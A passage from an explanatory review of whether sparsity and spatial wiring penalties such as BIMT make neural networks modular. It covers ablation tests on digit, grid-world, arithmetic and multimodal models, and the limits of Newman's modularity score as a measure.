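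These results also do not show that the two circuits are separate. The circuits could share many neurons, and Nainani did not test whether the network can still detect lines after the circle circuit is removed. The results suggest that BIMT makes a network easier to reduce to a few neurons, but they are weaker evidence that those neurons form functional modules.

### No clean parts, or hidden ones?

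The lack of clear modules may mean that digit classification does not divide into clean parts, or that the networks have parts that BIMT and its diagrams do not reveal.

Networks trained on digits show some grouping in their connections even without a distance penalty. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* compared each pruned network with 320 random shuffles of its own weights. Two thirds of the MNIST networks and all of the Fashion-MNIST networks were more clustered than every one of their shuffles. Only a tenth of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were more clustered than all their shuffles, and half were less clustered than all of them. Photographs may have fewer separable parts than digits, or the CIFAR-10 networks, which were only 42% accurate, may not have learned the parts that exist. Networks that memorize random images also become clustered,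 so the grouping in the MNIST networks need not correspond to anything about digits.

A more direct experiment suggests that a network can divide the work by digit but doesn't need to. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a convolutional network trained on MNIST with an additional loss that pulls neurons with the same preferred digit towards the same pattern of responses. As this loss became stronger, the neurons formed sharp clusters of digit specialists. A measure of how closely the neurons' overall organization matched the original fell from 1.00 to 0.28, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Specialists that appear only under such a loss are imposed by it, even though their borders match the ten classes.

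Limiting the connections between clusters of neurons does not reliably make the clusters specialize either. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR with a loss that encourages clusters with few connections between them. They first reported that the networks learned different, disjoint and smaller circuits. In a revised abstract, they report that the circuits were smaller but that the networks did "not exhibit more task specialization". Nainani similarly found that the penalties made circuits smaller, but did not show that the circuits had separate jobs.

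The network could still have parts that a diagram of its connections doesn't show. Nainani warns that forcing a network to use few neurons may make each one respond to a mixture of unrelated features. The diagram would then look simple even though each neuron had several functions.

In such a network, the parts might be visible only in combinations of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* applies this idea to pretrained vision models as well as to the recurrent networks discussed earlier. It uses images of the same scene in different artistic styles, and of different scenes in the same style, to learn a linear transformation that puts content in one set of combinations and style in another. A new image's nearest neighbours tended to share its content when compared using the first set and its style when compared using the second, although the same neurons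 contributed to both. A similar method separated grammar from meaning in language models.

The evidence is weaker for these models than for the recurrent networks, because finding similar images or sentences shows only that the information can be separated, not that the model uses the two sets for different jobs. The method also requires the researcher to name both functions in advance. For digits, the researcher would have to propose a division, such as loops and straight lines, then check whether removing one set of combinations impairs only the judgements that depend on it.

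Present evidence suggests that the network need not divide by digit, and no one has yet tested whether it divides by stroke. To test for both divisions, an experimenter could ablate small patches of neighbouring neurons in a trained BIMT network, record the accuracy for each digit, and compare the results with the effect of removing random sets of neurons with the same total weight. If a patch detects loops, removing it should harm recognition of 0, 6, 8 and 9 more than recognition of 1 and 7. Similar patches should also appear in networks trained from other seeds.

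### Spatial costs on natural images and language

Liu and colleagues left open whether BIMT would work for large language models. One practical obstacle is memory. In Nainani's experiments, training with swaps used almost one and a half times as much memory as training without them. Later work on larger models has mostly used a different spatial regularizer, which encourages neighbouring neurons to respond similarly. Researchers sometimes describe it as a substitute for minimizing connection length, because neurons with similar responses often need similar inputs.

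In this work, a module usually means a patch of neighbouring neurons that prefer the same kind of input. These neurons need not be connected to each other, so Newman's modularity score, which is based on how strongly groups are connected internally, does not measure this kind of module.

In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify photographs into 565 categories. They arranged the neurons of each layer on a sheet and penalized differences between the weights of neighbours. In the last layer, neurons that preferred faces, places or tools formed patches. In networks without the penalty, these neurons were scattered across the sheet. The penalty therefore seems to group neurons with similar preferences, while the photographs determine what those preferences are.

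Accuracy was 34.5% to 36.0% with the penalty, depending on its strength, and 36.9% without it. An ordinary convolutional network reached 43.2%.

Lu and colleagues also removed neurons, choosing them by how varied the preferences in a region were, not by category. With a moderate penalty, removing the quarter of neurons in the most varied regions reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 10.2%, while removing the quarter in the most uniform regions reduced it only to 29.1%. The varied region was in the centre of the sheet, and it moved towards the bottom right when they shifted every training image that way. As with the unused border pixels in MNIST, the network had adapted to where the useful information was. But these ablations do not test whether the face patch is needed to recognize faces.

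AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues ran such a test on a much larger scale in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026). They started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model that processes images, sound and text, and added trainable linear maps that place its activity on a single sheet. They then fine-tuned it with a loss that is lower when nearby neurons respond alike. When they suppressed the 10% of neurons in the vision part that were most selective for faces, the model could hardly identify any faces, but it still recognized most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the neurons selective for those other categories left face identification almost intact.

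This is much better evidence of functional modules than anything in the MNIST experiments, but it doesn't show that the spatial loss created them. A comparison model fine-tuned without that loss matched the response patterns of human brain regions about equally well, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar ablations work in models without a spatial layout. The experimenters also chose which neurons to suppress by their selectivity, so the test does not depend on where the edges of a patch lie. Most of the specialization probably existed before fine-tuning, and the spatial loss gathered it into places where people can see it. The loss did not measurably reduce accuracy on a test that combines images, sound and text, which was 43.8% with the spatial loss and 43.7% without it.

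The same model also developed patches for language. Some neurons responded more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, others more to arithmetic than to stories, and others more to questions about false beliefs. The difference in average response was 1.39 times the spread of responses for the sentence group but only 0.15 times for the false-belief group, so the false-belief group was barely selective. The suppression tests covered visual categories, so the function of the language patches is unconfirmed.

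Other researchers have produced similar maps in language models. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model in which restricting connections to nearby neurons produced an organized map of linguistic features. *TopoNets* (2025) introduces a spatial loss that works for both vision and language models and is partly inspired by the pruning of connections in the brain.

Specialized modules can also form in networks trained on natural images without a spatial cost. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided layers of an image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 modules and let only the most active module in a layer respond to each image. An additional loss, which did not use the class labels, encouraged one module to be clearly the most active for each image and balanced use across modules. On 100 classes of photographs, classes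 from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of standard training.

Here Rossigneux and Haroun imposed the number of modules and the rule that only one may respond, but the grouping of dogs with dogs came from the images. They also trained a version in which all the modules stayed active. Those modules specialized too, but they depended on one another and did not work well alone. A group of neurons can therefore have a clear preference for one kind of image yet be unable to do its part of the task alone.

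## Tasks whose parts overlap

Researchers do not know whether recognizing a digit divides into parts. The next four tasks have parts that are easy to name, but these parts share inputs, intermediate results or outputs, so no network can keep them completely apart. These tasks are less separable than the independent formulas but more separable than a fully entangled task.

### Learning a slope from one example

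Liu and colleagues also applied BIMT to a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It processes a sequence of inputs and has attention layers that let each position draw on information from earlier ones. In this experiment, the sequence contains one point (x₁, y₁) on a line through the origin, y = wx, followed by a new x. The network has to predict the new y. The slope w changes from one sequence to the next, so the network cannot store it in its weights and has to work it out from the example. This is called in-context learning. The correct answer is

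y = (y₁/x₁) × x

The task is a chain of two steps, like the distance formula. The first step divides y₁ by x₁ to find the slope, and the second multiplies the slope by a new x. The first step doesn't use x, and x₁ and y₁ affect the second only through their ratio, so the slope is a natural bottleneck. But a network could also calculate x/x₁ first and then multiply by y₁, which gives the same answer without finding the slope.

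Liu and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with 32 neurons at each position. They drew the slopes from 1 to 3 and the x values from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.00018 with BIMT, 0.00008 with vanilla training, and 0.00007 with an L1 penalty. The BIMT network still accounted for more than 99.98% of the variance in the answers, although its modularity score was only 0.16.

Active neurons were easy to see in the diagram. Several were correlated with the slope, but none determined it alone. Two pairs of neurons carried information about it jointly, in a nonlinear way. The wiring showed no one-neuron bottleneck like the one visible in the network for the distance formula.

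A pair of neurons can carry this information even if the network has not calculated the slope. If one neuron held x₁ and the other held y₁, the slope could be computed from their ratio, but the network would only have passed on its inputs. One way to check would be to scale x₁ and y₁ by the same factor while keeping the new x fixed. If a pair encodes only the slope, its activity should not change.

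### Moving along the axes of a grid

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* describes agents that learned by trial and error to move through small grids. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. A second task extended this to three dimensions. In a third, the grid contained two keys, and the agent had to go to the correct one. The reward was 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so the average return equals the success rate.

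The network received each object's position as coordinates relative to the agent, and every action was a step along one axis. This already separates much of the task into horizontal and vertical parts. If the goal is two squares to the right and one square up, the horizontal coordinate alone shows that a step right would help, and the vertical coordinate alone shows that a step up would.

Other parts of the tasks connect the axes. An obstacle blocks a step to the right only if it is directly to the right of the agent, so the network needs both of the obstacle's coordinates. In the key task, the signal that identifies the correct key matters for movement in every direction.

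The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and were trained with neuron swaps and the logarithmic version of the length-weighted penalty. As the penalty increased, the later layers were the first to separate into groups for the different axes, while the first layer still sent the same inputs to several groups. Swapping moved each coordinate close to the actions on its own axis.

| Task | Fall in return when modules appeared | Inputs shared by the modules at high penalties |
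|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, two dimensions | 11.4% | None |
| Obstacles, three dimensions | 12.5% | None |
| Keys | 0.8% | The signal identifying the correct key |

The modules in the obstacle tasks became fully separate, but the networks also relied less on the obstacles. As the penalty rose further, they eventually used only the position of the goal. Reaching a goal on an empty grid is separable, but avoiding obstacles ties the axes together. The penalty therefore seems to have imposed full separation partly by making the networks stop avoiding obstacles, the part of the task that they could not divide.

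In the key task, by contrast, both modules kept using the signal at every penalty in the main experiments. An agent that ignored it would have to guess between the keys. The networks shared only what the task required them to share, as one would expect if they discovered the modules.

When the researchers increased the penalty further in additional tests, both return and sparsity collapsed. One possible reason sparsity fell despite the stronger penalty is that they counted a weight as negligible only if it was below 1% of the largest weight in its layer. If the penalty shrinks all the weights to a similar tiny size, few fall below that threshold.

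### Disabling the modules for each axis

To test what the modules did, the researchers disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to −50. They ran each altered network for 10,000 episodes. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches the limit of 100 steps.

| Network | Axis of disabled module | Steps along that axis, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
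|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional obstacles | Forward/backward | 36%, 6% | 77%, 40% |
| Three-dimensional obstacles | Left/right | 43%, 6% | 77%, 45% |
| Three-dimensional obstacles | Up/down | 21%, 6% | 77%, 53% |
| Keys, strong penalty | Up/down | 51%, 2% | 94%, 35% |
| Keys, strong penalty | Left/right | 49%, 3% | 94%, 39% |
| Keys, weak penalty | Up/down | 50%, 5% | 99%, 40% |
| Keys, weak penalty | Left/right | 50%, 28% | 99%, 16% |

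These are functional modules because each controls movement along its own axis. The division was less complete with the weak penalty, where the agent still took 28% of its steps left or right after losing the module for that axis.

When the researchers reversed the signs of a module's parameters, the agent still moved along the module's axis but tended to choose the wrong direction. Reversing the signs in the left/right module of the three-dimensional network resulted in 97% of steps being to the left or right, and the success rate fell to 9%.

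It is less certain that the remaining modules kept working normally. The researchers argue that the modules did, because disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not increase the share of steps that ended in failure. But the published frequencies imply that disabling the forward/backward module lengthened the average episode from fewer than 3 steps to about 25. The share of episodes that failed rose from 23% to 60%. An agent that wanders without getting closer to the goal could have a low failure rate per step even if its other modules worked poorly.

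The same training method produced only one module for the video game Pong, in which the paddle moves along a single axis. This is evidence that the penalty does not always split a network.

The grid experiments are weaker evidence that the method can find a hidden division, because their inputs and actions were already split along the same axes. A harder version would give object positions along the two diagonals but keep the actions horizontal and vertical. Every action would then depend on both diagonal coordinates, and a network would have to combine them before it could form a module for each axis of movement.

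Sparsity also explains part of the separation. Penalizing distance and swapping neurons each made the modules more isolated, but both effects shrank as the overall penalty grew. The researchers suggest that strong pressure to use few connections forces the network to use separate routes regardless of where its neurons are.

Some of the structure in the diagrams does not reflect the task. In some runs of the key task, one of the four actions lost all its connections. The agent could still choose this action when the scores of the other three were low enough, so the missing connections result from the same redundancy as the unused output in the two-moons network.

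### Twenty tasks with shared subtasks

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) used BIMT to train recurrent networks on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. The tasks combine subtasks from a common pool. For example, in one task the network compares two stimuli and reports which is stronger. Another task adds a delay between the stimuli, so the network must also remember the first one.

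All 20 tasks use the same hidden neurons and outputs, and an extra input identifies the current task. An efficient network could have one cluster of neurons for each subtask and reuse that cluster in every task that includes the subtask. The modules would then correspond to subtasks rather than to the 20 tasks.

The researchers clustered the hidden neurons by how much each one's activity varied during each task. They then checked whether neurons in the same cluster were close together on a 20 × 20 grid, compared with 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. The clusters were significantly more compact than in the rearranged networks only after training with BIMT. With an L1 penalty or no penalty, the positions of the neurons in each cluster looked random.

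This test measures where the clusters are, but not what they do. Earlier research found similar clusters in networks trained without a spatial penalty, so the penalty explains why a cluster's neurons are next to each other but is not needed for clusters to form.

It is still unclear whether the clusters follow the shared subtasks. The researchers describe one cluster per subtask as an optimal solution, but did not report a test matching clusters to subtasks. Neurons could also have similar activity because their tasks present stimuli through the same inputs. The researchers also warn that clusters based on activity may mainly reflect correlations in the inputs, and may disappear when the inputs change.

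Ablation could show what each cluster does. If a cluster stores information during delays, removing it should reduce accuracy on tasks with a delay and barely affect the others. Removing a cluster that compares stimuli should reduce accuracy on a different but overlapping set of tasks.

The 20 tasks also do not require strongly connected modules, because a network can solve them even if each hidden neuron connects only to itself and to the inputs and outputs. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 84 harder tasks that require connections between hidden neurons, and again found that neurons with similar activity were close together. This extends the spatial result to harder tasks, but it does not test whether the clusters match subtasks.

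### Five arithmetic rules in one network

Shi and colleagues studied overlapping tasks in a network whose neurons had no assigned positions. The network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and calculated a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), keeping the last seven bits of each result. All five tasks used the same 14 input bits, and the last task combines two of the others, since a(a + b) = a² + ab. But each task had its own seven outputs.

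To measure specialization, they estimated how much removing each weight would change the outputs for each rule. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a weight's total effect that fall on the five rules, its score is

z = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (4/5)

The score is 0 if the weight affects all five rules equally and 1 if it affects only one. A weight that affects two rules equally scores 0.375. Shi and colleagues averaged these scores over the important weights in each layer, counting weights with larger effects more heavily.

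Without a penalty, the first two of the three blocks of weights leading into the hidden layers had median scores of 0.278 and 0.375. In the deepest block, discussed earlier, a strong L1 penalty raised the score from 0.277 to 0.883. A single weight would score about 0.883 if 95% of its effect fell on one rule and 5% on another. The middle block reached intermediate scores, while the first remained much less specialized. Doubling the penalty did not make the deepest block more specialized.

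This pattern follows the task's layout, in which the rules share inputs but have separate outputs. The output blocks probably contributed to the specialization in the deepest layer. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one output block, every weight leading into that neuron affects only one rule.

Separate outputs are not enough to produce modules, because the network without a penalty had them too. To measure their contribution, an experimenter could use one output block for all the rules and an extra input to select the rule. Csordás and colleagues used this arrangement for addition and multiplication and found the two operations hard to separate.

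Shi and colleagues also tested whether the specialized parts were reusable. They extracted one subnetwork of the weights that mattered most for addition and another for multiplication. To compute a(a + b), they used the first to calculate a + b, then gave the result and a to the second, without retraining. With strong L1 penalties, this combination was at least as accurate on the task as the full network. Calculating a² and ab separately and adding them also worked.

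The recombination result is better evidence of functional modules than the specialization scores, because the subnetworks still worked when the experimenters connected them in a new way. The experimenters could also recombine subnetworks in networks trained without a penalty, although those subnetworks were much larger. The penalty therefore made the subnetworks more compact, but some division by function existed without it.

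The subnetworks could pass this test without being very accurate. Shi and colleagues counted correct bits, so random guessing would be right half the time, and they compared the recombined network with a full network that also made errors.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues showed that the overlap between the rules affects learning. Giving ab or a(a + b) five times as much weight in the loss improved accuracy on all five rules. Giving the extra weight to a² or b² improved accuracy on that rule but reduced average accuracy on the others. Training one rule may therefore help or harm others that use the same inputs.

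### Parts spread across many neurons

In the five-rule network, the parts were visible in the effects of individual weights. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* looks for parts that are visible only in combinations of neurons. In one of its experiments, a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and an extra input specifies which of the two to report. Both judgements use the same hidden neurons and the same two outputs.

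The researchers learned a linear transformation that assigned some combinations of neurons to motion and others to colour. They then removed each set while the network performed the task. The accuracies below are averages over ten networks:

| Combinations removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| All the others | 72.4% | 72.0% |

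Removing the motion combinations reduced accuracy on motion judgements almost to chance and had little effect on colour judgements. Removing the colour combinations had nearly the opposite effect. Removing the remaining combinations harmed both judgements about equally (last row), which shows that the two judgements overlap in those combinations.

The researchers summarize such results with a score equal to the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or 0 if that difference is negative. The averages in the table give 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. Since guessing is right half the time, the highest possible score here is about 0.37.

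Choosing sets of individual neurons gave a score near 0, with or without rotating the activity first. Separating motion from colour also required stretching and skewing the activity, because the two sets of combinations were not perpendicular. This made the parts harder to find than those in the rotated copying network.

The separation depended on structure that was already in the trained networks, and a flexible transformation alone did not produce it. In control tests, random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and transformations fitted to shuffled answers scored about 0.01.

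The method also failed to separate tasks that share most of their computation. For the two tasks that compare stimuli with and without a delay, the best score was 0.05 in networks with softplus neurons and 0 in networks with tanh neurons. For two unrelated tasks, the best scores were 0.70 with softplus and 0.47 with tanh.

A network with modules can still score low when the tasks overlap. If the task with a delay includes everything in the simpler task and adds memory, damage to comparison will harm both tasks, while damage to memory can harm only the task with the delay. A high score requires that each task can be harmed without harming the other. A better test would measure damage to comparison and memory separately, even though neither is a complete task.

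### Reading the wiring of an entangled task

A wiring diagram shows each neuron as a point, so it can reveal only parts that line up with individual neurons. A dense diagram is therefore weak evidence that a task is entangled, as the mixed copying network illustrates.

Penalties on connections should make diagrams more informative. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* points out that dedicating each neuron to one function can keep the penalty low, because later neurons need to connect only to the ones they use. But a penalty does not always produce such neurons. The BIMT network for in-context regression still spread information about the slope over pairs of neurons.

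A search for linear combinations might also miss the slope. If one neuron encodes x₁ and another encodes y₁, no weighted sum of the two equals y₁/x₁ for every example. A researcher would have to test for the ratio itself, which requires some idea of what the network might be calculating.

A diagram that shows clearly separated modules can also be misleading. The networks for the obstacle tasks looked most modular when they had stopped using information about the obstacles. Before concluding that a network has divided an entangled task, a researcher should check that it still performs the parts that require information from more than one module.

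## Modularity scores compared across tasks

Liu and colleagues calculated Newman's modularity score, Q, for eight of the tasks covered so far. They trained five networks on each task with each method, and the table gives the average scores:

| Task | Vanilla | L1 penalty | BIMT | L1's share of BIMT's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 | 82% |
| Shared features | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 | 78% |
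| Chain of steps | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 | 74% |
| Two moons | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 | None |
| Modular addition | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 | 71% |
| Permutations of four objects | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 | 48% |
| In-context regression | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 | None |
| Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 16% |

The last column is not in the article but is calculated from the article's averages. For independent outputs, L1 raised Q by 0.305 and BIMT raised it by 0.374, so L1's increase was about 82% of BIMT's.

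### How much L1 achieves without distances

An L1 penalty ignores where neurons are, so any grouping it produces can't come from the layout. On the three formulas and modular addition, L1 alone produced 71% to 82% of BIMT's gain in modularity. These four tasks have known parts, so the result fits the view that pressure towards few connections reveals divisions the tasks already have. On two moons and handwritten digits, which have no agreed parts, L1 alone produced little or none of the gain, as one would expect if the distance penalty imposed the extra modularity.

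The remaining two tasks don't fit this pattern. Permutations have well-understood parts, yet L1 achieved only about half the gain. In-context regression and the distance formula are both chains of two steps, but L1's share was zero on one and 74% on the other. The share therefore depends on more than how separable a task is.

The figure for two moons is also imprecise, because the standard error of L1's gain is about 0.016, a third of BIMT's whole gain of 0.047. L1 could have had a real effect that five networks are too few to reveal. For in-context regression, the scores varied much less between seeds, so the lack of any gain from L1 is more reliable.

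A larger problem is that the L1 penalty may have been weaker overall than BIMT's. If both methods used the same λ, the average connection in a BIMT network with randomly placed connections would be about 7.7 times as long as in the L1 network for the formulas and two moons, 3.7 times for digits and 2.3 times for the other three tasks. This mismatch can't explain the pattern by itself, because it is largest for the formulas, where L1 came closest to BIMT. But a stronger L1 penalty might have achieved more on every task.

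In-context regression is the most suspicious case because the L1 penalty may have been too weak to change much. The L1 networks had almost the same loss and the same Q as the vanilla networks. The similar loss doesn't establish that the penalty was too weak, though, because L1 also left the loss almost unchanged on the shared-features formula, where it tripled Q.

L1 may create functional parts in a transformer even when the modularity score is flat. Shi and colleagues trained a small transformer on their five arithmetic rules with a sparsity penalty. For each rule, they could extract a subnetwork that still performed that rule and did worse on the others.

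*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* reports a better-matched comparison between a distance penalty and a plain L1 penalty. Its networks had 128 hidden neurons that communicated in brief pulses, and they classified spoken digits, a task without known parts. The distance penalty divides each length by the average length, which keeps its overall strength close to that of plain L1. Modularity kept rising up to the strongest distance penalty, but with plain L1 it peaked at a weaker penalty.

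This suggests that distance itself adds modularity, but a second measure, clustering, gave the opposite ranking. Clustering is the tendency of a neuron's neighbours to connect to one another, and plain L1 raised it more, relative to shuffled weights, than the distance cost did. At the strongest setting, the networks without a distance cost no longer used the connections between hidden neurons, and the researchers could remove them all without losing accuracy. We can therefore learn little from the modularity of those connections about how the networks solved the task.

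The table cannot rank the eight tasks by separability because they differ in too many other ways. The formula networks have three or four inputs, while the digit network has 784. The digit network's pixels also stay in place, while inputs can move in other networks. The table also lacks an entangled control like the four-pixel version of the retina task, where a connection cost raised Q even though the task has no separate left and right sub-questions.

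### Two groups cannot score above 0.5

BIMT's score of 0.581 for independent outputs is higher than any division into two groups can reach, so it cannot be the score of the two modules in the diagram.

Let s be the first group's share of the total degree, so the second group's share is 1 − s. The share of connection weight inside the groups is at most 1, and subtracting the share expected by chance gives

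Q ≤ 1 − s² − (1 − s)² = 2s(1 − s) ≤ 1/2

The modularity score reaches the limit only when the groups are equal and nothing connects them. For r groups, the limit is 1 − 1/r by the same argument, or about 0.667 for three groups.

The 0.581 average must therefore come from dividing networks into three or more groups. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.042, too small for more than one of the five networks to have scored 0.5 or less. BIMT's averages for shared features, addition and permutations also require more than two groups, as does the L1 average of 0.512 for independent outputs.

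Extra groups can raise Q even if they match nothing in the task. Take two separate chains of eight nodes each. Treating each chain as one group gives Q = 0.5. Cutting both chains in the middle gives four groups, each with three edges inside it and a total degree of 7. There are 14 edges in all, so

Q = 4 × (3/14 − (7/28)²) ≈ 0.607

The score has risen although the only real division is between the chains. Bagrow describes a related weakness, the resolution limit, whereby Q favours groups of a size that depends on the size of the whole network, regardless of the groups' quality.

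Some of the extra groups in the formula network could still be meaningful. The output y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) is a sum of two terms, and a network could compute each with its own neurons. The other output, (x₁ + x₃)³, doesn't divide this way. Without knowing which neurons fell into which group, one can't tell whether BIMT's lead over L1 reflects a cleaner separation of the two outputs or just a finer subdivision of the neurons that compute each one.

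A direct test would divide the neurons as the task does, with those serving y₁ in one group and those serving y₂ in the other, and calculate Q for that division under each training method. A perfect separation into equal halves would score 0.5. If L1 and BIMT both scored close to 0.5, the distance penalty would have added little to the separation already present in the task's formulas.

### Random graphs, rings and trees

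High modularity scores can also arise by chance. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of being connected. These graphs have no built-in modules, but their nodes can be grouped in so many ways that some grouping will have far more connections inside its groups than average. In a random graph of 200 nodes with about four connections each, the researchers typically found seven groups with about 36 internal connections each, compared with about 8 in a random grouping. This gives a modularity score of about 0.49.

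Chance modularity falls as a graph becomes denser. For graphs with S nodes and an average of k connections per node, they give the approximation

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/k)^(2/3)

Reducing the average number of connections from 32 to 4 thus raises the expected score fourfold, even if the remaining connections are random. In the table, BIMT's score is between 1.2 and 4.9 times the vanilla score. The approximation applies to unweighted graphs without layers, so it doesn't give an exact baseline for these networks, but it shows that removing connections could produce increases of this size without making the network more organized.

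The baseline also depends on how evenly the connections are spread. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* reports that the highest scores of several kinds of random graph follow a single curve when rescaled by the ratio of the average square root of the degree to the average degree. According to the paper, a fair comparison therefore needs random graphs with similar degrees. A single cut-off would not suit all eight tasks, since a digit network with a few highly connected neurons has a different chance level from a formula network.

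Preferring short connections raises the score further. Guimerà and colleagues calculated Q for a ring in which each node connects to its z nearest neighbours on either side:

Q ≈ 1 − √(2(z + 1)/S)

A ring of 100 nodes, each connected to its five nearest neighbours on each side, has a Q of about 0.65. A random graph with the same number of nodes and connections would score about 0.27. The ring scores higher because its connections are short, even though it has no natural division into modules. A distance penalty could raise Q in the same way on any task, so BIMT could score higher than L1 even if the task had no separable parts.

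The modular addition networks raise a similar question because Liu and colleagues describe them as tree-like. Bagrow calculated Q for regular trees in which a root has several branches, every branch keeps splitting, and each main branch forms a group. For a tree with three main branches and 22 nodes, where every node below the root splits in two until the tree ends, his formula gives

Q = 3 × (6/21 − (13/42)²) − (3/42)² ≈ 0.565

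The BIMT networks for addition averaged 0.535. A plain tree with three branches scores slightly higher, whatever its branches compute. The comparison is rough because the trained networks have weighted connections and 59 outputs, most of which probably draw on several branches. The ablation results are better evidence that the branches in one of these networks affect its answers.

Denser groups do not necessarily score higher either. In another of Bagrow's examples, 100 nodes that all connect to one another form one group, and a tree attached by a single link forms the other. The score peaks at 0.5, below that of the small three-branched tree. Having few connections between branches raises a tree's Q.

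Testing the groups for statistical significance does not remove this problem. Bagrow tested whether the least well-connected member of each group had more links inside the group than chance would predict. In one large tree, about 91% of the groups found by a popular algorithm passed. Bottlenecks separate these groups, but the test does not show that the groups do different jobs.

Liu and colleagues did not report a shuffled-weight control like the one used for paired images, though shuffling may be a poor baseline for networks this sparse. An alternative would be to rearrange the connections at random while keeping each neuron's degree and the mix of short and long connections. A score above that baseline could not come from sparsity or short connections alone.

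### What the reviewers asked

The table exists because the first reviewer of the BIMT article asked how many modules the networks had and how modular they were, and suggested Newman's method. The reviewer found the definition of modularity unclear and thought it "questionable whether some of the resulting network structures have modules". The journal *Entropy* published the reviews with the replies from Liu and colleagues.

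Liu and colleagues responded by adding the eight-task table, and they repeated their experiments with five seeds at the same reviewer's request. The reviewer then recommended publication. The table gives a score for each task but not the number of modules, so it answers only the second half of the question. The number matters because a network divided into two groups can't score above 0.5.

According to the reply, Liu and colleagues hoped for dense connections within modules, so that each module could compute something useful, and sparse connections between modules, so that people could understand how they relate. Q can be high without dense connections within modules, as it can be for trees. A BIMT module can also compute something useful with very few connections, so density may be the wrong criterion for networks trained to be sparse.

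Another reviewer was more favourable and put less weight on any score. This reviewer valued the correspondence between network structure and task properties, and thought it supported the idea that one could inspect a network and "infer properties of the task". This correspondence is better evidence than Q of whether modules are discovered. Almost any sparse network can have a high score, but a random division of four inputs into two pairs would match the independent formulas only one time in three, and the networks also have to connect the inputs to the right outputs. The reviewer worried that larger networks would vary more between training runs, making a typical structure hard to identify.

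The first reviewer also questioned whether BIMT was useful if it made performance worse. Liu and colleagues replied that BIMT encourages sparsity and modularity together, so they could not tell which caused the loss of accuracy. In response to this question, they revised the article to call for disentangling the two and defining task modularity.

Later experiments show that the two can come apart. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, trained recurrent networks on three decision tasks, using data from neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse. In some variants, the recorded activity determined the starting weights, and the neurons' real positions determined which connections the penalty affected most. Two of the best variants differed only in how the penalty measured the ease of communication between neurons:

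| Variant | Modularity | Accuracy on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measure of communication | Q of about 0.4 to 0.5 | 91.7%, 86.5%, 94.8% |
| Alternative measure | Much weaker | 98.5%, 88.0%, 95.1% |

The second variant had highly structured, sparse connections without strong modules but was at least as accurate. A third variant used the direct measure but started from ordinary random weights. Its Q was also about 0.4 to 0.5, even though its weights were nearly uniform and it performed poorly on two of the tasks. So a spatial penalty can produce a high Q in a network that has not learned its task well.

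Pruning can have a similar effect on larger models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made the weights of a vision transformer more modular but not its computation. To separate sparsity from modularity, an experimenter would have to compare networks with the same number of useful connections and then ablate their groups, since Q could differ even if the computation did not.

### Low-dimensional inputs as another explanation

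Networks may form clearer modules on small tasks because of how the experimenters present the inputs. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) studied networks that had to apply different rules in different contexts, much as a shopper may want ripe bananas to eat today but unripe ones to eat later in the week.

A network that decides which bananas to buy might receive ripeness as one number and the day of eating as another. No weighted sum of the two can separate the bananas to buy from those to leave, because the effect of ripeness reverses with the day. The network has to combine the two inputs in its hidden layer, and one simple solution is to use one group of neurons for today and another for later. If it instead has a separate input for each of the four combinations, such as "ripe, for today", a weighted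 sum of the inputs is enough, so the hidden layer doesn't need two groups.

The first kind of input is low-dimensional because the number of dimensions grows only with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables need ten dimensions. The second kind gives each combination of values its own dimension, so the same ten variables need 1,024.

Johnston and Fusi varied the input gradually between these extremes and trained each network on between 1 and 20 tasks per context. They measured modularity as the share of hidden neurons that were active in only one context. Specialized groups appeared when the inputs were low-dimensional and disappeared once the inputs were mixed enough, regardless of the number of tasks. With mixed inputs and enough tasks, the network could still represent the contexts with separate combinations of neurons, although no single neuron was specialized.

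Their explanation is that the network learns from whichever part of the input allows faster progress. It forms groups if the separate variables are strong enough for it to learn mainly from them, but not if the mixed signals allow faster learning. None of this involved a preference for short connections. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) make the claim for complex behaviour more generally, with context-dependent tasks as one example.

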